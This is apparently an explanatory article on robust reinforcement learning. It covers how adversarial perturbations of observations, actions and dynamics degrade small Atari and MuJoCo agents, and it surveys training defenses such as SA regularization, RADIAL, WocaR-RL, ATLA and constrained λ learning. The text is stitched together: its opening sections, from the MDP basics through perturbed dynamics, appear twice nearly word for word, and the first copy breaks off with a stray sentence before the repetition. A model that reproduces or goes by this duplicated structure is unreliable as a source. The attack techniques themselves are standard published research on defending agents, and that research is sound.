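# What robust reinforcement learning costs and how well its defenses withstand attack

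## Agents, perturbed observations and the returns that are compared

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts, receives a numerical reward that scores the outcome, and over millions of steps shifts toward the actions that score well. Robust reinforcement learning tries to keep agents working when something interferes with their observations, their actions or their environment. The interference may be accidental, such as a drifting sensor, or chosen by an attacker to do as much harm as possible. Researchers judge success by how much reward an agent earns with and without the interference. Most of their evidence comes from small agents that steer simulated bodies or play old Atari games, so the numbers below describe those agents and not reinforcement learning in general.

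### The decision process

The standard way to model an agent's situation is as a Markov decision process (MDP). Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, explain its parts using the example of a car. The state describes the car's surroundings at one moment, such as the positions of other cars and the color of the traffic light. An action is a move such as braking or turning right. After each action, the agent receives a reward, which is positive if the car gets closer to its destination and negative if it hits a guardrail, and the environment moves to a new state. The process is "Markov" because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

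A policy is the rule by which the agent turns an observation into an action, and in nearly all the work discussed here that rule is a neural network. Comparing policies requires a single number. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses the usual one, the expected discounted return. This is the average, over the randomness in the process, of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward of one point per step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100 points. The theory uses this discounted sum, but experimenters mostly report the plain sum of rewards over an episode (one run from start to finish), averaged over many episodes. The experimental returns quoted below are of that kind.

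Two training algorithms appear often. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) collects new experience with the current policy and makes actions that did better than average more likely. Its clipped objective discourages large changes in any one update. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the return that would follow from each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. It can also learn from stored experience gathered by earlier versions of the policy.

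Papers usually test PPO agents on control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In tasks such as Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, the agent moves a jointed body forward by setting continuous forces at its joints. The observation is a list of physical readings, 17 numbers long for Walker2d and 376 for Humanoid. DQN agents usually play Atari games, where the agent sees the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 gray pixels, and picks one of a handful of joystick moves. The agents' networks are small by current standards. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, still use policies with two layers of 64 units.

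### How the concern arose

Researchers already knew that tiny, deliberate changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, asked whether such changes also work against a network that chooses actions. They trained agents on four Atari games with three algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C), then altered the images that the trained policies received.

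Their tool was the fast gradient sign method. The attacker takes the action the policy currently favors and computes how the network's preference for that action would respond to a small change in each pixel. Every pixel then moves by the same small amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction weakens the preference. In symbols the perturbation is ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where J grows as the network's output moves away from its own favorite action. In many cases ε = 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the agent's score by half or more. That is about a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can represent, so no viewer could notice it. (It also means that storing the picture as an 8-bit image would erase the attack, which makes the result a finding about the network more than about any camera.)

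Huang and colleagues also tested black-box attackers, which, unlike white-box attackers, cannot read the target network's weights. These attackers computed the perturbation on a different network trained for the same game. The less the attacker knew, the less damage it did, but for most games perturbations computed on an agent trained with a different algorithm still lowered the score significantly. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, also found, independently and at the same time, that very small perturbations easily fooled the policies they tested.

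This early attack is computed from one frame and pushes the agent away from its preferred action, on the assumption that this action was the right one. It does not account for whether the substitute action lowers the score, either immediately or fifty steps later. An attacker who did account for this could presumably do more harm, but measuring how much more requires a definition of the worst possible outcome.

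### The state-adversarial decision process

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) defined the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), which most later work uses. It adds to an ordinary MDP an adversary ν and, for every state s, a set B(s) of states that the adversary may show the agent in place of s.

1. The environment is in the true state s.
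2. The adversary picks a false state ν(s) from B(s) and shows it to the agent.
3. The agent acts on what it sees, drawing its action from π(· | ν(s)).
4. The environment pays the reward and moves on from s, the true state, under that action.

Their example is a car with an error in its GPS reading. The error leaves the car where it is but makes the planner steer as if the car were somewhere else, so the car hits a wall that it would have missed with a correct reading. In an SA-MDP, errors cause harm only in this way, by changing the agent's actions. Agents in an older model, the partially observable MDP, also have imperfect observations, but their errors follow fixed probabilities, while the errors in an SA-MDP are the most harmful ones permitted.

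With no limit on B(s) the adversary could show anything and the problem would be trivial. The usual limit is an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε,

B(s) = { ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε },

which lets the adversary change every coordinate of the observation at once, each by at most ε, and do so afresh at every time step. The radius ε is the perturbation budget. For the MuJoCo tasks Zhang and colleagues measure it on normalized readings, so that one ε can apply to joint angles and velocities alike, with 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.075 for Hopper (budgets differ between tasks, and a score without its ε says little). For Atari they use 1/255, one brightness step of an 8-bit image. That is enough to turn a vanilla DQN, one without any robustness training, from an agent that wins every game of Pong by the maximum 21 points into one that loses every game by 21.

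A three-state example in the same paper shows how far apart the two situations can lie. The agent has two actions and γ is 0.99. The best ordinary policy collects a point at every step, for a return of 100 from any starting state. Now let the adversary show any of the three states in place of any other. It can make this policy choose the wrong action everywhere, and the return drops to 0. A policy that tosses a coin in every state earns 50, with or without the adversary, because it ignores its observations and false ones cannot mislead it. (For some SA-MDPs no policy is best from every starting state at once, a complication that bears on whether robustness has to cost anything.)

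### Perturbed actions and perturbed dynamics

Attackers can target more than an agent's observations. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they alter the state space, the action space, the reward function or the model, and *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the attacker act on any component of the MDP. For trained agents, the most important targets besides observations are actions and dynamics.

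When the adversary perturbs actions, the agent sees the true state, but its chosen action is altered before it reaches the environment, as a faulty motor might do. When the adversary perturbs dynamics, the observation and action are both intact, but the environment responds differently than it did in training because, for example, the robot is heavier or the floor is more slippery. A robust MDP formalizes perturbed dynamics. It replaces the single table P of transition probabilities with a set of possible tables, and the agent seeks the policy whose return is highest under the worst table in the set. Experimenters also disturb the body directly. In *UACER* (2025), for instance, the adversary is a second agent that applies bounded external forces to a simulated walker or cheetah while both agents see the true state.

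I think the three are different kinds of thing, and a reader who treats them as one kind could easily repeat that mistake throughout their reading of the literature.

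## Agents, perturbed observations and the returns that are compared

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, through trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward based on the outcome, and over millions of steps shifts toward actions that earn more reward. Robust reinforcement learning tries to keep agents working when something interferes with what they observe, what they do, or the world around them. The interference may be accidental, such as a drifting sensor, or come from an attacker who picks the most harmful disturbance available. Researchers judge success by how much reward an agent earns with and without the interference. Most of their evidence comes from small agents that steer simulated bodies or play old Atari games, and it may not extend to larger systems.

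### The decision process

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2022) explains its parts with a car. The state describes the surroundings at one moment, such as where the other cars are and what color the traffic light is. An action is a move such as braking or turning right. Each action brings a reward, which is positive if the car gets closer to its destination and negative if it hits a guardrail. The environment then moves to a new state. The process is "Markov" because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

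A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent turns an observation into an action. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) compares policies by their expected discounted return, which is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … averaged over the randomness in the process. Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The theory uses this discounted sum, but experimenters mostly report the undiscounted sum of rewards over an episode (one run from start to finish), averaged over many episodes.

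Two training algorithms come up often: proximal policy optimization (PPO) and the deep Q-network (DQN). PPO collects new experience with the current policy and shifts the network toward actions that did better than average, using a clipped objective that discourages large changes in any one update. A DQN estimates the return that would follow each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. It can also learn from stored experience that earlier versions of the policy gathered.

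PPO agents usually perform control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In tasks such as Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, the agent must make a jointed body move forward by setting continuous forces at its joints. The observation is a list of physical readings, with 17 numbers for Walker2d and 376 for Humanoid. DQN agents usually play Atari games, where the agent sees the last four screen images, each reduced to 84 by 84 gray pixels, and picks one of a handful of joystick moves. The MuJoCo policies are especially small, and Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, still use networks with two layers of 64 units.

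### How the concern arose

Researchers already knew that tiny, deliberate changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested whether such changes also work against a network that chooses actions. They trained agents on four Atari games with three algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C), then altered the images that the trained policies received.

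Their tool was the fast gradient sign method. The attacker takes the action the policy currently favors and computes how the network's preference for it would respond to a small change in each pixel. Every pixel then moves by the same small amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction weakens the preference. In symbols the perturbation is ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where J grows as the network's output moves away from its own favorite action. In many cases ε = 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the agent's score by half or more. That is about a quarter of the smallest step an 8-bit image can represent, so no viewer could notice it. (It also means that storing the picture as an 8-bit image would erase the attack, which makes the result a finding about the network more than about any camera.)

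Huang and colleagues also tested black-box attackers, which, unlike white-box attackers, cannot read the target network's weights. These attackers computed the perturbation on a different network that played the same game. Attackers that knew less did less damage, but for most games even perturbations computed on an agent trained with a different algorithm lowered the score significantly. Kos and Song (2017), working independently at the same time, also found in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* that very small perturbations easily fooled deep policies.

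The attack is computed from a single frame, though. It pushes the agent away from its preferred action, which is assumed to be the right one, without accounting for whether the substitute lowers the score, immediately or fifty steps later. An attacker who accounted for this could presumably do more harm, and measuring how much more requires a definition of the worst possible outcome.

### The state-adversarial decision process

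*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defined the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), and Andam and colleagues still use that definition six years later. An SA-MDP adds to an ordinary MDP an adversary ν and, for every state s, a set B(s) of states that the adversary may show the agent in place of s.

1. The environment is in the true state s.
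2. The adversary picks a state ν(s) from B(s) and shows it to the agent.
3. The agent acts on what it sees, drawing its action from π(· | ν(s)), where π is its policy.
4. The environment pays the reward and moves on from s, the true state, under that action.

Their example is a car with an error in its GPS reading. The car's true position is unchanged, but the planner steers as if the car were somewhere else, and the car hits a wall. In an SA-MDP, observation errors do harm only by changing the agent's actions. Agents in an older model, the partially observable MDP, also have imperfect observations, but those errors follow fixed probabilities, while the errors in an SA-MDP are the most harmful ones permitted.

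With no limit on B(s) the adversary could show anything and the problem could become trivial. The usual limit is an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε,

B(s) = { ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε },

which lets the adversary change every coordinate of the observation at once, each by at most ε, and do so afresh at every time step. The radius ε is the perturbation budget. For the MuJoCo tasks Zhang and colleagues measure it on normalized readings, with 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.075 for Hopper (budgets differ between tasks, and a score without its ε says little). For Atari they use 1/255, one brightness step of an 8-bit image. That is enough to turn a vanilla DQN, one without any robustness training, from an agent that wins every game of Pong by the maximum 21 points into one that loses every game by 21.

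A three-state example in the same paper shows how far apart the two situations can lie. The agent has two actions and γ is 0.99. The best ordinary policy collects a point at every step, for a return of 100 from any starting state. Now let the adversary show any of the three states in place of any other. It can make this policy choose the wrong action everywhere, and the return drops to 0. A policy that tosses a coin in every state earns 50, with or without the adversary, because it ignores its observations and false ones cannot mislead it. (In some SA-MDPs no policy is best from every starting state at once, which bears on whether robustness has to cost anything.)

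### Perturbed actions and perturbed dynamics

Attackers can target more than an agent's observations. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by whether they alter the state space, the action space, the reward function or the model. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the attacker act on any component of the MDP. After training, the main alternatives to false observations are corrupted actions and altered dynamics.

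When the adversary perturbs actions, the agent sees the true state and chooses an action, but the adversary corrupts the command before it reaches the environment, as a faulty motor would. When it perturbs dynamics, the observation and command are intact but the environment responds differently, for example because the robot is heavier than it was in training or the floor is more slippery. A robust MDP formalizes this by replacing the single table of transition probabilities with a set of possible tables, and the agent seeks the policy whose return is highest under the worst table in the set. Experimenters also disturb the body directly, as in *UACER* (2025), where the adversary is a second agent that applies bounded external forces to a simulated walker or cheetah, and both agents see the true state.

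A policy protected against one kind of perturbation may still be vulnerable to another. The coin-tossing policy is immune to false observations, but a heavier body or a shove from the side can hurt it as much as any other policy. The kinds of perturbation also differ in what the agent can learn during an episode. In an example from Grand-Clément, the agent keeps returning to a junction where one action leads to a state worth one point and the other to a state worth nothing, and it does not know which action is which. A policy that chooses with the same probabilities at every visit can guarantee only half the possible reward. A policy that remembers the result of the first visit collects the full reward from the second visit on. At γ = 0.9, its return is about 4.3, compared with 2.4 for the policy with fixed probabilities. Remembering helps because the agent correctly observes which state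 it reached, but in an SA-MDP the adversary may falsify that observation.

### Four returns and their order

Any claim about an agent's robustness assumes a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, how often, and what it knows about the agent. Given a threat model, four quantities describe how well the agent performs.

- The nominal return is what it earns with no perturbation. Papers also call it clean return or natural reward.
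- The worst-case return is the true minimum over all the perturbations that the threat model allows.
- The attacked return is what it earned under a particular attack, or the lowest figure from a set of attacks.
- The certified return is a proven lower bound on what it earns under every allowed perturbation.

Three of them stand in a fixed order:

certified return ≤ worst-case return ≤ attacked return.

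The right-hand inequality holds because the minimum is taken over all allowed attacks, including any that is actually used. The left-hand inequality holds because the proof covers all of those attacks. The worst-case return also cannot exceed the nominal return, since the adversary can leave the observations unchanged, but the return under a particular attack can. The vanilla PPO agent that Zhang and colleagues trained on Humanoid averaged 5,271 points undisturbed and 5,648 under random noise, a difference well within the scatter between episodes. Their strongest attack reduced the same agent's return to 884.

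The worst-case return of a fixed policy can be computed when there are few states. Zhang and colleagues give a recursion that checks every permitted false observation at each state, finds the one whose resulting action yields the lowest reward plus discounted future value, and repeats until the values converge. The minimum can be taken state by state because B(s) constrains each state separately. Grand-Clément shows that without such structure, in general robust MDPs, evaluating even one fixed policy may be NP-hard. Going through every state is also infeasible when a state consists of 17 real numbers, let alone 376. In practice, researchers therefore bound the worst-case return from above with attacks or from below with proofs.

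The four returns are occasionally equal. On Pong, Zhang and colleagues trained a DQN and proved that, at every frame of their test episodes, no perturbation within the budget would change its action. An attacker limited to that budget therefore cannot change the score, and all four returns are 21. On RoadRunner, the same method could certify fewer than half of the actions, although the attacks they tried did not lower the score at all. That agent may be robust, but there is no proof, and in 2020 Zhang and colleagues thought a certified reward impossible for most tasks. Certification has since become a separate line of research, which *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) distinguishes from empirical defenses.

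Most published evidence therefore consists of returns measured under attack. A low return proves, within sampling error, that the agent is weak under that threat model, but a high return may mean either that the agent is strong or that the attack is weak. Two Walker2d agents from Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference. One was trained with vanilla PPO and the other with SA-PPO, which penalizes how much the policy can change when observations are perturbed within a set budget. Both agents faced the same budget, ε = 0.05, and the figures are average returns over 50 episodes.

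| Agent | No attack | Random noise | Critic attack | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla PPO | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| SA-PPO (convex relaxation) | 4,487 | 4,475 | 4,572 | 4,343 | 2,168 |

Under the first three attacks alone, both agents would have appeared robust, with the vanilla agent marginally ahead. The critic attack reduced the vanilla agent's return by less than 1%, but the Robust Sarsa attack reduced it by 80%.

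A known flaw in the critic attack helps explain the gap. The attack uses the value estimate that PPO learns during training, which rates states, so it looks for a false observation that would be a bad state to be in. But the damage depends on what the agent does in the true state after seeing that observation. Robust Sarsa first learns a separate estimate of how good each action is in each state, then searches for the false observation that triggers a bad action. Maximal action difference, which pushes the action as far as it can from the original, did little harm to the vanilla agent here, though on Humanoid it cut the vanilla return to 1,140.

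The return of 2,168 is not the worst case for SA-PPO either. Combining Robust Sarsa with maximal action difference lowered it to 2,076, and an untested attacker, such as one trained with reinforcement learning, could lower it further. Andam and colleagues now run 2,328 trained attackers against each agent and report the lowest return across three families of attack. That return is a far better estimate of the worst case, but it is still only an upper bound.

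To judge a claim of robustness, we therefore need to know how much return the robust agent loses when nobody attacks, and which attackers it withstands, including their budget and their knowledge of the agent. For this pair of agents, the loss without an attack was about 3% of nominal return.

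## How robust agents are trained

Ordinary training scores an agent only on how it acts on true observations, so it doesn't train the policy to act similarly when an observation is slightly false. Robust training methods do this in one of two ways. Some collect experience while an attack is running. Others collect experience without one and add a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

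### Naive adversarial training

The oldest defense comes from image classification. In the usual method, described in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022), engineers first train the model normally, then continue training it on inputs that an attack has altered. The attack is often projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small gradient steps and moves the input back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. For an agent, engineers repeat this training in a loop.

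1. The attacker computes a false observation from the agent's current networks.
2. The agent acts on it, and the environment responds from the true state.
3. The training algorithm updates the policy on this experience with its ordinary loss.

Zhang and colleagues ran the critic attack during 50% or 100% of PPO's training steps. Earlier researchers working with DQN put attacked frames into the agent's store of past experience. The method requires only the gradients of the agent's own networks and adds some gradient computations at every attacked step.

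An agent is harder to train this way than a classifier. A picture of a cat keeps its label after an attack, so the classifier always has a correct answer to learn from, while the agent has none. A false observation changes the agent's action, which changes where it goes next, so the attack also changes the data the agent learns from. The agent also practices only against the attack used in training, and the critic attack is weak. Zhang and colleagues found that in most environments this kind of training either destabilized learning or left the agent open to stronger attacks.

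### The SA regularizer

Their alternative starts from a theorem about the SA-MDP. It bounds how much return the strongest adversary can take from a policy π, whatever the starting state:

loss of return ≤ α · maxₛ max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)).

The total variation distance D_TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of actions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The constant α depends on the discount factor and the largest possible reward, but not on the policy. In practice, α is so large that the bound guarantees little, but the bound still gives a reason to reduce how much the action probabilities can change when the observation changes within B(s).

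To get a usable penalty for PPO, Zhang and colleagues replace the total variation distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, which bounds it from above and is easier to compute. A PPO policy for continuous control draws each action coordinate i from a bell curve whose center μᵢ(s) comes from the network and whose spread σᵢ is the same in every state. The penalty then reduces to

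R_PPO = ½ Σₛ max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} Σᵢ (μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s))² / σᵢ²,

where the outer sum runs over the states that the agent visited. It is half the squared shift of the intended action, measured in units of the policy's own randomness.

A plain gradient search for the maximum over ŝ gets stuck if it starts at ŝ = s, because the penalty and its slope are both zero there. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds random noise to the gradient steps, so the search can move away from s and find an ŝ with a large penalty, though perhaps not the largest. Convex relaxation instead computes guaranteed bounds on the network's output over all of B(s), and training then minimizes an upper bound on the true maximum.

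Interval bound propagation is the relaxation that needs the least computation. It passes a range of values through the network layer by layer and computes a lower and upper bound on each unit's value. These bounds are loose because the calculation doesn't account for how units depend on each other. If two units always have the same value, somewhere between −1 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic places it between −2 and 2. Loose bounds make the penalty stricter than the threat requires.

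A DQN picks one action outright, so the total variation distance is either 0 (the top action stays the same) or 1 (it changes), and a quantity that jumps like this has no useful gradient. SA-DQN uses a hinge instead:

R_DQN = Σₛ max{ max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} max_{a ≠ a*} [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }.

Here a* is the action with the highest estimated value at the true state, and the bracket is another action's estimated value at the false state minus that of a*. The bracket is negative as long as a* still has the higher value. Once a* leads by at least the small margin c, widening the lead no longer lowers the penalty.

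Both forms need access to the network's weights and a budget ε fixed before training. They need no extra experience, and according to Zhang and colleagues, an efficient relaxation slows the computation of the penalty by only a constant factor. But neither form accounts for reward, so SA-PPO penalizes a harmless change of action as much as a fatal one of the same size.

### RADIAL

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, build the penalty out of the training loss itself, which does depend on reward. Their method, RADIAL, minimizes

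κ · L_nom + (1 − κ) · L_adv,

where L_nom is the ordinary loss, L_adv is a loss that allows for perturbations, and κ lies between 0 and 1.

For PPO, L_adv is an upper bound on the loss at every observation in B(s). PPO's loss multiplies an action's advantage (how much better it did than the policy's average in that state) by a ratio whose numerator is the action's current probability. RADIAL computes the range of that probability over B(s) and uses the end that gives the highest loss, which is the lowest probability when the advantage is positive and the highest when it is negative. Lowering L_adv therefore raises the minimum probability of good actions under perturbation and lowers the maximum probability of bad ones.

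Oikarinen and colleagues derived a similar upper bound for DQN, but another penalty worked better. It looks at the interval in which each action's estimated value can lie and penalizes overlap between the interval of the action taken, a, and that of every other action y:

L_adv = average of Σ_y Q_diff · max(0, highest Q(y) − lowest Q(a) + ½ Q_diff).

Q_diff is the amount by which a is better than y at the true observation, or 0 if it is not better. Suppose a is worth 10 and can fall to 8. An action y worth 6 that can rise to 9 contributes 4 × (9 − 8 + 2) = 12. An action y worth 9.8 that can rise to 11.8 overlaps far more but contributes only 0.2 × (11.8 − 8 + 0.1) = 0.78, because confusing two nearly equal actions loses almost no value. The overlap penalty does not carry over to continuous actions, so the PPO version keeps the upper bound. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped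 Opportunistic Curriculum* also builds on the overlap version for its DQN agents.

RADIAL needs the same access as SA and no attacker. Oikarinen and colleagues say it takes 2 to 10 times less compute to train than SA, and they use interval bounds to keep the compute low. The difference probably comes more from the type of bound and the size of the network than from the loss. When Andam and colleagues trained both on MuJoCo with the same bounding library and the same number of steps, RADIAL took 2.4 hours and SA took 2.2.

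The PPO loss still measures the effect of perturbations one step at a time. Its states and advantages come from an agent that was not under attack, so the loss does not capture where a series of slightly wrong actions would lead.

### WocaR-RL

Some policies are fragile even when their networks are smooth. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that can walk home by two routes. Both are safe when nobody interferes, but one passes right beside a bomb, where a very small change of action is enough to kill the agent. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem in an agent that crosses a grid using an exact table of values instead of a neural network. An adversary that can only make the agent see a neighboring square instead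 of its own still drives it into a trap repeatedly. A smoother network would not fix this problem, because the agent needs a different route.

WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust RL) estimates the return each action would bring if the agent were under attack from then on. It trains an additional network, the worst-attack critic Q_w, to make this estimate from ordinary experience, without running an attack.

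1. For the next state s′, convex relaxation gives the set of actions that some observation in B(s′) could trigger.
2. The critic's target is r + γ · min Q_w(s′, a′), with the minimum taken over that set. (Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions.)
3. A policy loss, L_wst, makes actions with a high Q_w more likely.
4. A second policy loss, L_reg, is the SA penalty with each state weighted by the difference between its best and its worst action value.

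Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the next state offers three actions with worst-attack values of 50, 20 and −10. If an attacker can trigger only the first two, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8. If the policy were smooth enough that only the first could occur, the target would be 50.5. If a loose relaxation wrongly included the third, the target would be −8.9. The penalty in step 4 matters because a smoother policy leaves the attacker fewer actions to choose from. The penalty has more weight in states where a mistake would do more harm, such as when the ball is close to the agent's paddle in Pong.

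The complete loss is L_RL + κ_wst · L_wst + κ_reg · L_reg. Liang and colleagues prove that repeating step 2 with the exact set of actions converges to the true worst-case value, and that using a set with extra actions gives a lower bound on that value. The trained critic has no such guarantee because it is a neural network fitted to samples and, for continuous actions, the minimum comes from 50 steps of gradient descent.

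WocaR-RL adds one more network to train and the bounds to compute. It needs no additional steps in the environment, because it calculates the effect of a hypothetical attack without carrying one out. Liang and colleagues report that training an Atari agent for 6 million frames on the same hardware took about 18 hours with WocaR-DQN, 17 with RADIAL-DQN and 35 with SA-DQN.

### ATLA

Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021, returns to training the agent on attacked experience but uses a much better attacker. In an SA-MDP, if the agent's policy stays fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which its action is the perturbation and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore train the adversary, which, unlike the critic attack, learns to lower the return of the whole episode.

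ATLA gives the agent and the adversary separate networks and repeats two phases.

1. With the adversary fixed, the agent collects a batch of experience from perturbed observations, and PPO updates the agent.
2. With the agent fixed, the adversary sees the true state and proposes a perturbation, which the program clips to the budget. The agent acts on the result, and PPO updates the adversary on the negated rewards.

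In the experiments, each phase is one update. The agent has to learn from the perturbed observations throughout. It did worse when Zhang and colleagues used the true states for its policy and advantage updates instead.

The agent's problem is harder than the adversary's because, against a fixed adversary, the agent faces a partially observable MDP. The best action then generally depends on the history, not only on the latest observation. One false reading may fit several true states, but a sequence of readings, together with the agent's own actions, can rule most of them out. On the grid with the traps, a solver for partially observable MDPs found a policy with eight memory states that almost eliminated the adversary's effect. Such solvers cannot handle tasks as large as MuJoCo's, so ATLA instead uses a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which is a recurrent network that carries information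 from one step to the next.

Training can also include a penalty on the policy. Zhang and colleagues train their recurrent agents with one such penalty, the SA regularizer, and find its maximum with two steps of SGLD because convex relaxation of an LSTM takes a lot of computation.

ATLA does not need the agent's gradients to train the adversary, but each adversary update uses a batch of experience that does not train the agent. Liang and colleagues therefore count the method as doubling both the samples and the computation. They also note that a learned adversary may be weaker than the optimal one.

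### The weight on robustness

SA, RADIAL and WocaR-RL share a common form, which Andam and colleagues write as

L_DRL + λ · L_robust,

the ordinary loss plus λ times a robustness loss. In SA-PPO λ is simply the weight on the penalty. RADIAL fits after division by κ, which gives λ = (1 − κ)/κ, so that κ = 0.8 corresponds to λ = 0.25. WocaR-RL has two such weights.

Training with λ = 0 produces a vanilla agent. As λ grows, training gives up more of the ordinary objective to reduce the robustness loss. At very large λ, SA favors policies that ignore their observations, like the coin-tosser in the three-state example, because their penalty is exactly zero. Such policies earn little on any task that requires using observations. Useful settings lie in between, but the trade-off between nominal return and robustness is not always steady. On Hopper, Zhang and colleagues increased SA-PPO's weight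 step by step without ever matching ATLA's performance under attack, and the agent lost much of its nominal return at the largest weight.

Researchers usually choose λ by training agents at several values and keeping the best. Zhang and colleagues tried weights from 0.003 to 1 for PPO. For DDPG, an algorithm that outputs a single continuous action, they tried 30 to 1,000 on most tasks, so even the smallest of those weights was 30 times the largest for PPO. Values of λ therefore can't be compared across algorithms or penalties. A published score for a regularized agent reflects one choice of λ, and the ranking of two methods can depend on which value each paper chose. Naive adversarial training and ATLA have no λ, and their nearest equivalents are the share of training steps under attack and the budget of the training attack.

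### One family of bounds

The three penalties came from different arguments, and researchers had noticed that adding SA to the other methods tended to help. In September 2026 Andam and colleagues offered an explanation. Let G be the gap between a policy's nominal and worst-case return, and let D be the total variation distance between what the policy does undisturbed and what it does under the strongest adversary, averaged over the states that the undisturbed policy visits. Then three bounds hold:

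- SA: G ≤ α₁ · D
- RADIAL: G ≤ −E[A(s, a_adv)] / (1 − γ) + α₂ · D
- WocaR-RL: G ≤ −E[A_w(s, a)] / (1 − γ) + 2α₁ · D

E is an average over the same states. A is the ordinary advantage, and a_adv is an action the policy takes under attack. A_w is the advantage when the attack continues from then on, and a is an action the policy takes without an attack. All three bounds follow from a 2017 inequality by Achiam and colleagues on the difference in return between any two policies. The inequality contains a function of the state that can be chosen freely. Setting it to zero gives the SA bound (with a small error in the 2020 constant corrected), setting it to the policy's ordinary value function gives RADIAL's, and setting it to the negative of the policy's worst-case value function gives WocaR-RL's.

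In RADIAL's bound, the first term would be the whole gap if an attacked agent visited the same states as an undisturbed one. The SA term covers the drift into other states, which RADIAL's one-step loss leaves out. That is a good reason to combine the two, although a term in an upper bound may not be what limits an agent in practice.

The WocaR-RL bound is equivalent to the SA bound. By a standard identity, its first term equals −G, so the bound is G ≤ −G + 2α₁D. Adding G to both sides and halving gives the SA bound. Andam and colleagues prove one version of the WocaR-RL bound by reversing these steps, doubling the SA bound and subtracting G from both sides. The bound is therefore true, but it provides no separate reason to include a worst-attack critic. Andam and colleagues use "WocaR-RL" for the critic's loss alone and "WocaR-RL + SA" for a separate variant, whereas the method that Liang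 and colleagues published already included a weighted SA penalty.

### Learning λ instead of choosing it

Andam and colleagues also turn the problem around. Instead of fixing a price for robustness, they set a requirement and let training find the price. The policy must maximize nominal return while the gap stays below a limit Δ, which they set to a fraction η of the current nominal return. At η = 0.2, an agent earning 5,000 points may lose at most 1,000 to the adversary. The weight λ becomes a Lagrange multiplier, a price on breaking the constraint, and after each batch it changes according to

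λ ← max(0, λ + ν · (C − Δ)),

where C is an upper bound on the gap and ν a small step size. While C exceeds the limit, λ rises and the policy updates put more weight on robustness. When C falls below it, λ declines. Regularized training as described above is the special case in which λ never moves.

The approach is called RaC, for robustness as a constraint. RaC-SA takes C from the SA bound, and RaC-Radial takes it from the RADIAL bound. RaC-Mono has no η and instead requires that the worst-case return never fall from one update to the next, which it checks using a bound based on the worst-case advantage.

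The working algorithms only approximate this scheme. They compute their constants from the largest reward or advantage in the current batch, not the largest possible one. They also omit the terms for how far the policy moves in one update and rely on PPO's clipping to keep that movement small. Andam and colleagues calculate how far the constraint can fail as a result. The algorithms rescale the robustness gradient to the length of the return gradient so that a large constant in C cannot dominate the policy update. Because C can be much larger than the true gap, λ may keep rising even when the agent already meets the requirement. Setting η to 0.2 therefore does not guarantee that the agent will lose at most 20%.

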